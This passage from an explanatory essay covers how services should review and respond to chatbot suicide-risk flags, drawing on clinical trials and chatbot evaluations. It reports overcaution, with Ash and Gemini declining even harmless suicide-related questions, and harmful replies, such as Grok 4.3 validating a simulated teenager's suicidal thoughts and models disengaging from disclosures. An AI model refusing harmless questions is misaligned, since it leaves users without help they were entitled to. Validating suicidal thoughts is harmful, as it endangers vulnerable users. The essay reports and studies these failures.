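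Busier services leave many people without an answer. Swaminathan and colleagues note that in 2020 the American National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the largest number of texters at imminent risk write between midnight and 4 a.m. A company whose reviewers work office hours would have nobody on duty then.

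A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 5.6 people each working 30 hours a week. Keeping two on duty in each of 20 languages would take 224 people, however few flags came in. Crisis Text Line offers its American service in English and Spanish, according to Interconnected. For a language without reviewers, a company could translate the conversation, but a translation can lose the slang or dialect that made the software uncertain. It could instead send such cases to a local crisis service, if one is willing and has the staff.

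The conversation continues while a case waits in the queue. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a user in crisis may cause harm, and that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. The software should therefore rescore the case after each new message and move it up if the risk rises. *Detecting Crisis* listed this as a future improvement, because Crisis Text Line's model at the time read only the opening messages.

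The chatbot could also support people while they wait for a human. *When AI Listens First* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a helpline where a language model speaks to callers first, to sort them and offer emotional support. Such a model can help plan the service, but only a trial can show whether talking to the software while waiting makes people in crisis safer.

The service also has to decide in advance what happens if no reviewer is available, because otherwise a flag waiting in a full queue gets no response. A helpline link needs no reviewer, so it can appear at once. For anything stronger, the service should set a time limit and a default response based on the harms of acting and not acting. If the limit is ten minutes and the default is to contact an on-call counsellor, someone will still see the student's message at 3 a.m.

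## What the reviewer should be shown

An on-call counsellor who opens the student's message may see only a risk rating of "moderate". The screen could also show a probability or range, the reason for any doubt, the phrases that raised the score, the trend over recent weeks, what is still unknown and a suggested next step. Each of these takes time to read, and experiments with clinicians suggest that some can make decisions worse.

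### Pop-ups and passive alerts

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran a randomised trial of suicide-risk alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They chose neurology clinics, where some patients have a raised risk of suicide but staff don't screen everyone. When a patient checked in, a model used their health records to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the system randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up window or a passive alert. The passive alert was a line reading "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient's summary panel. Hovering over it opened the same window.

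Over six months, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians. The last column of the table covers patients with similar estimated risk at the same clinics a year earlier, before the alerts began.

| | Pop-up | Passive alert | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Notes record a risk assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

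The pop-up made the rate of decisions to screen about 11 times as high. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times as high, but 18 is the odds ratio. The notes are a stricter test than the decisions, because a clinician could choose to screen with a click, and 58 of the 121 who did so recorded no assessment. Even so, the rate of recorded assessments was nearly three times that of the year before.

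Clinicians recorded fewer assessments with the passive alert than they had with no alert. The system randomised visits, not clinicians, so the same clinician could receive both kinds of alert. Some may have come to treat the lack of a pop-up as a sign that nothing was wrong. The trial can't confirm this, but a company that makes some flags more prominent should check whether its reviewers start to neglect the others.

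The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevented suicide attempts or deaths. No patient in either group had recorded suicidal thoughts or a recorded attempt in the following 30 days, although the model's estimates averaged about 3.3%, which implies about 19 attempts among 561 patients. The centre's records could have missed attempts treated elsewhere, but the gap suggests that the estimates were much too high for these patients. If so, printing them on the alert would have given clinicians a precise but misleading number.

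### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many alerts, most of them false, can start to dismiss them without reading them. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, list it as one reason alerts often improve care less than their designers hoped. They tested a pop-up and a sidebar version of a prompt to prescribe a heart-failure drug, because they thought the sidebar might cause less fatigue. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that trust sometimes collapsed after clinicians saw the software make mistakes, even when it was performing as well as expected.

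Walsh and colleagues name fatigue as a drawback of pop-ups but did not measure it. Their trial is unlikely to have caused much, since its 289 pop-ups came to about four per clinician in six months. A platform reviewer who spends 30 hours a week on flags, at ten minutes each, sees 180. If 12% of flags are right, about 158 are false alarms. The 42% response rate from Vanderbilt is therefore a poor guide to how such a reviewer would behave.

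A company could reserve pop-ups for flags with a substantial chance of high risk, including those equally likely to be low or high risk, and leave confident moderate ratings in the ordinary queue. To detect fatigue, it could mix messages that clinicians have already rated into the queue and track how often reviewers dismiss the high-risk ones late in a shift.

### Words, percentages and ranges

Clinicians disagree about whether they want risk expressed in numbers. Research cited by Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* suggests that those who assess people for courts and secure hospitals have tended to prefer words such as "high risk". For *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026) interviewed 15 doctors and nurses in Britain's NHS, who tried the OxSATS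 calculator on two invented patients. Eleven preferred its percentages to labels, and participants criticised labels as misleading and outdated.

The same clinicians wanted guidance on what percentage should worry them. More than half thought the estimate for the higher-risk patient was too low. They may have been right, but someone used to the label "high risk" could find any accurate probability of death too low, because such deaths are rare even among high-risk patients. The clinicians' preferences also don't show that percentages lead to better decisions. Both researchers work in the same Oxford department as Fazel, who helped develop the tool.

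The format of a risk estimate can also change a decision. *Communicating Violence Risk* describes an earlier experiment in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". The researchers suggested that people find frequencies easier to picture. The experiment did not involve suicide, but it is a reason for a company to use one format for every flag, so that reviewers treat equal risks the same way.

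Another advantage of frequencies is that the developer has to name the group and the outcome. A reviewer who reads "Clinicians would rate 45 of 100 messages like this as high risk" is unlikely to mistake it for a forecast of death. If the reviewer also sees that clinicians would give that rating to only 12 of every 100 flagged messages overall, they can judge whether 45 is a lot.

A range can show how much the estimate depends on missing information. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* presents OxMIS, a suicide risk calculator for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. If a clinician leaves some of the 17 items blank, the calculator reports the lowest and highest estimates that the missing answers would allow. Its developers also removed the option of a high-risk category, partly because a cutoff of 1% had a sensitivity of only 55%.

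A chatbot message leaves out almost all the information needed to rate risk, so a range covering every possibility would be too wide to use. It would be more useful to show how one missing answer would change the rating, for example "low if she has no suicidal thoughts, high if she has a plan". The reviewer would then know what to find out, which they couldn't learn from a range such as "between 5% and 80%".

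Nurses' reactions to ranges have been mixed. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) surveyed 42 nurses about graphs of prediction intervals. The nurses reacted badly to the simplest intervals, which they found unclear, and one asked to see the factors behind the result. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people planning staff rotas were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence was unrelated to their performance, so a drop in confidence isn't necessarily harmful, and asking reviewers whether they feel more confident is a poor way to choose a display.

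### Trend and missing information

Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015), in *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, propose replacing low, moderate and high with four judgements about a patient:

- how the person's risk compares with that of a stated group
- how it compares with their own risk at an earlier time
- what they could draw on in a crisis
- what foreseeable changes could make things worse

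Software that reads messages can help with the comparisons by reporting, for example, that a user's score is higher than 95% of flagged scores, or that the user had no flags last month and six this week. The screen should show the number of messages alongside the number of flags. Recent changes need their own line because a risk estimate may not reflect them. Clinicians whom Ouaret Sorr and Ryland interviewed pointed out that many of OxSATS's inputs are fixed, so its estimate may hardly change when the same patient comes back.

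Software usually can't tell whether the student has a friend nearby or an exam result due on Friday. The screen should show "support: not known" rather than omit the line, so that the reviewer doesn't assume somebody checked. It should also clearly distinguish a student who denied intent from one who wasn't asked about it.

### How stated doubt changes decisions

Experiments on showing uncertainty have used medical images and other tasks very different from mental-health flagging, and their results give little reason to expect that a confidence score alone will help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people accepted more recommendations when the software was confident than when it wasn't, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the software. In another experiment, hedged wording made people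 accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

A general caution on every flag, such as "this rating is uncertain", could do harm if reviewers took it as a reason to dismiss flags. Suppose 12 of 100 flags are true cases, and a reviewer follows up 80 flags but can't tell which are true. On average, those 80 include 9.6 true cases. If the caution cuts the follow-ups to 50, the average falls to 6. At the earlier values of 100 units of harm for a miss and 4 for a false alarm, the 3.6 extra misses add 360 units, while avoiding 26.4 needless follow-ups prevents only about 106.

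The opposite danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when they should question it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using software that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The score was low for some of the software's wrong predictions, so it could not always warn them. The study did not compare the experts with a group who saw no score.

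Showing uncertainty can increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed software's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Higher trust and faster review are improvements only if the physicians still catch the software's mistakes, which neither figure measures.

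Some clinicians ignore good advice from software. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the software's correct answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the software was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. So a display that makes reviewers more sceptical of the software would help some of them and make others perform worse.

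Asking reviewers to record their own rating before they see the software's could reduce both problems. Reviewers could still change their minds, but the company would see who always does and who never does. In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*, physicians estimated the risk of a bloodstream infection before and after seeing the software's prediction. They detected more infections afterwards, with no change in specificity. In 18 cases of infection, they raised a risk they had first rated very low. Part of the gain may have come from thinking about the patient twice, but a flag could also prompt a second look.

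Knowing why the system is uncertain is more useful to a reviewer than knowing how uncertain it is, because ambiguous text calls for more context, while disagreement between models may call for a reviewer who knows the slang or dialect. The explanation has to be short, because *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat the output as either right or wrong. One line is probably enough, placed beside the risk level, where *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends showing confidence.

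A company could test its review screen by randomly assigning reviewers to different versions and comparing their decisions with a clinician panel's. The test would need about 200 high-risk messages per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of those messages that reviewers dismiss.

### Suggesting the next step

An unfair suggestion on the screen can still influence a reviewer. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

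Some participants saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice appeared either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence. The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that clinicians would call the police, where 1 means no difference.

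| What clinicians saw | African-American men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two figures for the biased recommendation differ from 1 by more than chance would readily explain. Participants with clinical training reacted in much the same way as the others, so their training gave little protection.

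Describing the risk instead of recommending an action also weakens the effect of good advice. Clinicians had 2.74 times the odds of calling the police when the unbiased model recommended it, but 1.57 times the odds when it only flagged a risk of violence. Adam and colleagues used written scenarios and measured whether decisions differed between groups of men, not whether the decisions were correct. The biased model also suggested calling the police more often overall, which may be why clinicians ignored its flags.

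Whether the software recommends an action or only describes the evidence should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. Reading the earlier messages unnecessarily takes only a few minutes, so the software can recommend it outright. It shouldn't recommend a police visit. Instead, it should describe the evidence and let the reviewer work out the response from the service's written rules.

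### What a highlighted phrase shows

Highlighting can help a reviewer find the relevant part of a long conversation. The two main methods are to estimate which words affected the classifier's score and to train a separate model to pick the phrases that a human rater would cite to justify a risk level.

Thomas and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure each word's effect in chats from the German youth helpline. The method adds words in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a classifier scores the student's message 0.10 without either of two phrases, 0.20 with only "worn out", 0.40 with only "can't see the point" and 0.60 with both.

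- "worn out": (0.20 − 0.10 + 0.60 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.15
- "can't see the point": (0.40 − 0.10 + 0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.35

The two values add up to 0.50, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60. They accurately describe how the classifier reached its score, whether or not the score is right. If the student was complaining about a statistics module, "can't see the point" would still get 0.35.

Thomas and colleagues found that self-reference, negation and absolutist language raised the score. This agrees with earlier research, but a reviewer can't learn much about one student from a highlighted "I" or "never". The researchers warn that explanations based on single words may miss effects that depend on word order. The classifier was also much worse at separating suicidal thoughts from more advanced risk than at recognising chats with no suicidal content, so the highlights may look most persuasive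 where the rating is least reliable. Their display uses different colours for words that support the rating and words that count against it, which is worth copying because it lets the reviewer see the evidence on both sides.

*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the other type, built for a competition that used 1,635 labelled Reddit posts. The system collects phrases around words related to suicide, scores each phrase and keeps those above 0.50. A message like the student's, which has no such word, might therefore get no highlights.

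The system also deletes the highlights whenever it gives a post the lowest level, Indicator, so that they never contradict the rating. In testing, it rated 550 posts as Indicator, and 37 of them belonged at a higher level. A reviewer of one of those 37 would see a low rating with no highlights and could take their absence as confirmation. The researchers had also removed 23 Indicator posts from the phrase data because raters had marked phrases in them, so the phrase test left out posts on which the rule would have failed.

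Shelat and colleagues, who entered the same competition, point out that the raters' manual never defines which phrases justify a risk level. A model given a general instruction to find those phrases scored 0.48, while one that learned from the raters' own choices scored 0.78. The team's finished system also gives the phrase-finding models its predicted risk level. If that level is wrong, the models may pick phrases that support it.

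Wrong advice can come with an explanation as easily as right advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. A panel of experts scored each choice from 0 to 1. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones, and they were about equally confident each time. The drop with wrong advice was too large to put down to chance, though the gain with correct advice could have been chance.

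Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of the facts from the patient's history that it was based on. They scored 0.298 when a wrong recommendation had no explanation. The explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but the margins of error overlap, so the study doesn't show that they made matters worse. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed the wider research and found that explanations had mixed effects and that clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A reviewer should therefore use highlights to decide where to start reading, with the full conversation one click away.

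### Two versions of one flag

The table shows how a bare and a fuller version of a flag on the student's message might look. Only the fuller version shows whether the classifier's output is concentrated on moderate or split between low and high.

| On the screen | Bare flag | Fuller flag, concentrated output | Fuller flag, split output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Moderate | Moderate, confident | Low or high, cannot tell |
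| How clinicians would rate 100 such messages | – | 5 low, 90 moderate, 5 high | 45 low, 10 moderate, 45 high |
| Reason for doubt | – | Little doubt | Ambiguous text; models agree on the split |
| Phrase that raised the score | – | "can't see the point" | "can't see the point" |
| Trend | – | First flag in three months | First flag in three months |
| Not known | – | Intent: not asked | Suicidal thoughts and intent: not asked |
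| Next step | – | Counsellor to write today | Read earlier messages now |

A counsellor who sees only a "moderate" flag will probably arrange a follow-up and open the next case. If the output was split, clinicians would rate the messages of 45 in every 100 such students as high risk, yet those students would wait for the follow-up. Experience wouldn't correct the mistake. If half of all "moderate" flags are concentrated and half are split, the counsellor will learn that about 25 in 100 are high risk, when the true figures are about 5 in 100 for concentrated flags and 45 in 100 for split ones.

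If a flag reads "moderate, confident", the counsellor can write to the student without spending ten minutes on her history. If it reads "low or high, cannot tell", there is no middle rating to act on, so the counsellor has to look for evidence of which it is. If her earlier messages show a week of complaints about a statistics module, the counsellor can close the flag. If they show that she has been withdrawing from her friends for a month, the counsellor should contact her immediately. If they show neither, somebody has to ask her.

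## What the user should be told or asked

While a counsellor reads the student's earlier messages, the student is waiting for the chatbot to reply. The chatbot has to respond before anyone knows whether she is at risk, and she could be hurt by being ignored or by being treated as an emergency.

### Five possible responses

The table compares five responses to a moderate flag. A false alarm here means using the response with someone who doesn't need it, and a miss means not using it with someone who does.

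| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with care | A slightly solemn reply about a statistics module | A cheerful reply passes over what she wrote, and she may not try again |
| Ask a direct question | She is surprised, and may feel accused | Nobody learns whether she has suicidal thoughts |
| Show a helpline | Brief irritation | She has to look for help herself |
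| Offer a person | A counsellor's time | She has only software to talk to |
| Tell her about the flag | She feels watched and may write less openly | Other people act on a mistake she could have corrected |

A service can combine these responses, but chatbots often get the first one wrong. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested how eight language models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Without special instructions, the replies were risky mainly because the models paid too little attention to the disclosure or refused to engage. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer and may have made them riskier. A response protocol developed by clinicians reduced both risk and refusals. A company that passes its flags to the chatbot should therefore also tell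 it how to respond.

Adding a helpline number does not make a bad reply safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines to a simulated teenage girl while validating her suicidal thoughts. A tester who checked only for a helpline number would have passed that reply.

Researchers know less about the harm of telling someone about a flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, used a language model to judge which conversations deserved a flag. The model's prompt included the claim that being flagged is "jarring and distressing" for someone who isn't suicidal. The claim is plausible, but it is an assumption rather than a finding.

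### What a question can settle

Of the five responses, only the direct question is meant to reduce the uncertainty. The C-SSRS screener can do this with a few questions because each answer determines what to ask next.

| The screener asks about | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to be dead | At least low risk; continue | Continue |
| Thoughts of suicide | At least low risk; continue | Skip to suicidal behaviour |
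| Thoughts of a method | At least moderate risk; continue | Continue |
| Intent to act | High risk; continue | Continue |
| A plan, with intent to carry it out | High risk; continue | Continue |
| Suicidal behaviour | High risk if recent | The earlier answers decide |

If the student truthfully answers that she has no thoughts of suicide and no history of suicidal behaviour, her risk on this scale is low at most. If she does have such thoughts, her answers to the next three questions show whether her risk is low, moderate or high, which the classifier could not determine from her message.

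However, people don't always answer truthfully. Suppose 80% of people at high risk report intent when asked, and 5% of everyone else appear to, perhaps through sarcasm or a misunderstanding. The table applies these invented rates to the two "moderate" messages, assuming the classifier's probabilities match what a clinician would conclude from an interview.

| Chance of high risk | Split output | Concentrated output |
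|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 45% | 5% |
| After she reports intent | 93% | 46% |
| After she reports none | 15% | 1.1% |

A question is worth asking if the answer could change the response. At the earlier threshold of 3.8%, a counsellor should write to the person who sent the split message whatever she answers, because even a "no" leaves a 15% chance of high risk. The answer matters more for a police visit, because 15% is below the 20% threshold for a visit. For the concentrated message, the answer decides whether a counsellor should write. With the earlier harm values, asking first reduces the expected harm from 3.8 to about 1.2, so it is worthwhile if the question itself does less than 2.6 units of harm.

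She may also not answer. If 30% of people at high risk ignore the question and 20% of others do, silence raises the chance that the split message came from someone at high risk from 45% to 55%. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a service to treat silence as a "no".

*Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* shows that asking flagged users questions can add useful information, but that many don't answer. Researchers in China sent direct messages to 12,486 users of Weibo, a social network, after a model had identified suicidal thoughts or behaviour in their comments. About 35% completed the assessment, and the researchers counted 1,403 responses as valid, which was 11% of the people contacted. Of those respondents, 6% had a specific suicide plan, 43% had a vague one and about half had none, so the same kind of flag had covered people who needed very different follow-up. The people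 who didn't give valid responses may have been at higher or lower risk than those who did.

*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* reports that adding an explicit question about suicide significantly improved a model that analyzes people's written answers. People often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless asked, so a classifier that relies on unprompted mentions will miss some cases.

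### Whether asking causes harm

*Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* concludes from the evidence that discussing suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. Many people fear instead that asking about suicide could put the idea in someone's head. In a 2015 survey cited in the article, 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

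*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial by Gould and colleagues that tested whether asking about suicide plants the idea. In a youth screening programme, students who were asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who weren't. Among students already at high risk, those who were asked had less distress and less suicidal behaviour. This is good evidence that asking doesn't plant the idea, at least when adults run the programme and can offer help.

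A chatbot's question differs from a clinician's. The student was working on her course and, unlike a patient at an appointment, wasn't expecting personal questions. She may also have read about police visits and deny suicidal thoughts to avoid one. A clinician can hear her voice and wait through a silence. Most importantly, a clinician who hears "yes" will normally stay and help, and can arrange care. A company should decide what happens after a "yes", including at 3 a.m., before it lets its chatbot ask.

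The wording of the question matters too. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) examined 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts in recorded British outpatient visits. A question such as "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?" makes "no" the easy answer. A chatbot with a badly worded question would repeat it to millions of people, but its developer could also compare wordings across far more conversations than any clinician could.

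Some chatbots fail to ask questions or encourage further conversation when a user may be at risk of suicide. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees helped assess OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Judd tested only this model but says others may behave similarly. *The Goldilocks Zone* tested five earlier AI tools on suicide-related searches and found that only 11% of replies asked a follow-up question. Its example of such a question is an offer to help find someone to talk to, which wouldn't reveal whether the person was in danger.

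### Thirty questions about suicide

McBain and colleagues (2025) studied a related decision, whether a chatbot should answer a question about suicide. They wrote 30 questions and asked psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to rate, from very low to very high, the risk that someone could use an answer to enable suicide. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* identifies the versions as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

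ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined to answer any very-high-risk question, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, but were less consistent on those between the two extremes. ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions but only 73% of low-risk ones. Gemini seldom answered any question about suicide directly, and did not even name the US state with the highest suicide rate.

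The clinicians rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question, not how much danger the person asking was in. These can differ, since a novelist might ask a question that nobody should answer and someone planning suicide might ask for a harmless statistic. The results therefore can't show whether chatbots recognise people at moderate risk. According to the review, chatbots generally match clinicians at the extremes of risk and fail in the middle. But in one study it cites, of veterans' cases, three chatbots together rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high.

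*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) later tested three newer OpenAI models and Ash on McBain's questions. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating of the risk of answering | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 89–93% | 89–93% | 27% |
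| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 became less direct as the risk rose, but GPT-5.1 answered more of the high-risk questions than the medium-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues say that Ash adjusted more appropriately to risk. Ash answered none of the most dangerous questions directly, but it also gave no direct answer to 95% of the safest ones, where a refusal protects nobody and may make the user feel under suspicion.

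A low rate of direct answers also doesn't show how the chatbot responded instead. It could gently ask why the user wants to know or paste in a standard refusal, and neither would count as a direct answer. For a moderate flag, which of these responses the user gets matters more than how often the chatbot answers directly.

### Banners that missed the greater danger

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives medical advice to the public. It can also display a "Help is available" banner that links to crisis hotlines, as heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the tool in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 60 medical scenarios and presented each under 16 conditions, for example with a different race or gender, or with someone else playing down the symptoms.

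According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the banners appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves. Thoughts about a method raise the risk level on the C-SSRS screener, so the banners were less reliable for people a clinician would have worried about more.

According to Medical Brief, OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. An update may have fixed the banners, and Mount Sinai acknowledges that the study tested the system at only one point in time. The study also contained few mental-health cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) counts three pairs among the 60 scenarios.

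Fraile Navarro and colleagues mainly dispute another of the study's findings, that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of medical emergencies as less urgent than they were. The original instructions made the model choose one of four letters for urgency and barred it from asking clarifying questions. When the critics gave the same 60 scenarios to six other models, the error rate on the four emergency scenarios was 17% with the original instructions and 50% when the models could answer patient-style messages in their own words. Every reply counted as an error in the second test recommended same-day care, which the judges scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these replies also said to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present.

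Across the 60 scenarios, 37% of the free-text replies included a question for the patient, and 60% included more urgent advice that depended on something the patient would have to check or report. A test that scores only the first reply can't show whether the advice would have been right once the patient answered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests with scripted answers to the model's questions. A company could test moderate flags the same way, by scripting answers for a student who is tired of her course and for one who is suicidal, then checking that the chatbot responds to them differently.

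This criticism doesn't rebut the finding about the banners. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested neither the banners nor ChatGPT Health, and a crisis banner can appear before the user answers a question.

### Anthropic's banner

Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in a December 2025 post that a classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. If it detects either, the site displays a banner with ways to reach human support. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts.

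The company's written protocol extends detection to users who want help for someone else in distress. The banner can therefore appear because of the topic and tells the user nothing definite about themselves, so a false alarm does little harm. For the same reason, the company can't treat the number of banners as a count of people at risk.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that a detection system separate from Claude triggers the banner, that they can dismiss it, and that using the resources has no consequences for their account. It also explains why false alarms are preferable to missing someone who needs help, saying "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity". That is reasonable for a banner but wouldn't justify a more intrusive response. Once shown, the banner doesn't reappear for about two hours, so someone who dismisses it and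 gets worse an hour later has to look for help on their own unless Claude mentions it in its reply.

Anthropic tested Claude's replies but did not publish the classifier's error rates. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios, where the test also checked for clarifying questions. Anthropic also wrote ambiguous single messages, including indirect expressions of distress, but the post gives no score for them, and that score would have been the most relevant one for the student.

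The audit of Ash in *Beyond Simulations* shows why a service shouldn't rely on a banner alone. Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to search 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases. The classifier had detected 456 of the flagged conversations, so it missed 15% of cases (80 of 536) even if all 456 were real. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources. Clinicians did not check conversations that the language model left unflagged, so the classifier may have missed more.

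### How people react to helpline messages

In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, researchers showed people examples of the help messages that platforms display. Some liked the range of help on offer, while others said that international helplines weren't relevant to the United Kingdom. Choosing helplines by location, as Anthropic does, deals with that complaint. One participant thought that suggesting a break from the screen might help someone with moderate depression, but that suggesting enjoyable activities was unlikely to help someone planning suicide. This problem is harder to fix because it's often unclear which of those two people is reading.

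*Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* cites research in which suicidal users found formal online help too impersonal and lacking in new advice, and sometimes felt hopeless after using it. A person who has already seen a helpline number many times may take another one as an attempt to end the conversation. The chatbot can reduce that risk by continuing to talk after it gives the number.

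These studies record opinions and don't show how many people call a helpline after seeing a message, or whether the call helps. A company could measure the first by counting how many people use the link, but a low count could mean either that the message put people off or that most of them didn't need it.

### Telling the user a probability

There is a good case for telling the student what the software concluded, because the rating is about her, it may lead a stranger to read her messages, and she is the person best able to correct it. Partnership on AI (2026), an organisation that develops guidance on AI, notes that chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. Some people might welcome an assessment. In *Designing Microblog Direct Messages to Engage Social Media Users With Suicide Ideation*, 54% of 725 Weibo users with suicidal thoughts wanted the articles linked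 in such direct messages to include a psychological assessment with feedback. However, that feedback would be on answers they had chosen to give, whereas the student would be shown a probability she hadn't requested.

Showing the user a number could do real harm. If the screen showed "45%", the student would probably read it as the chance that she will die by suicide, not as the share of such messages that clinicians would rate as high risk. A frightened person might also take the number as proof that something is wrong with her. Someone in great distress who sees "5%" could decide that her problems aren't serious enough for help. A user who wanted to avoid attention could also reword her messages until the number fell.

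The number also doesn't help her correct the mistake, because she doesn't know how a hundred clinicians would rate her message. She does know whether she was writing about a statistics module, so she should be told that the software couldn't determine which of two things she meant. This is honest about the uncertainty, and she can resolve it in one sentence.

A service should therefore leave the number out by default and give it, with an explanation, to users who ask. It should tell the user about a flag before another person reads or acts on it, unless the delay would endanger her. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature warns the user that it may alert someone she has chosen. For a banner that only the user sees, a link to an explanation like Anthropic's is enough.

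| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The text has two plausible readings | "You sound worn out, and I can't tell how bad things are. Are you having thoughts of suicide?" |
| The user has answered no | "Thank you for telling me. If that changes, you can tell me, and this helpline is there too." |
| A person is about to read the conversation | "Our software marked this conversation because it may be about suicide. It can be wrong. A counsellor will read it, and you can tell them if we misunderstood." |
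| The user asks about her rating | "The software couldn't tell whether you meant your course or something more serious. It can't predict what you will do." |

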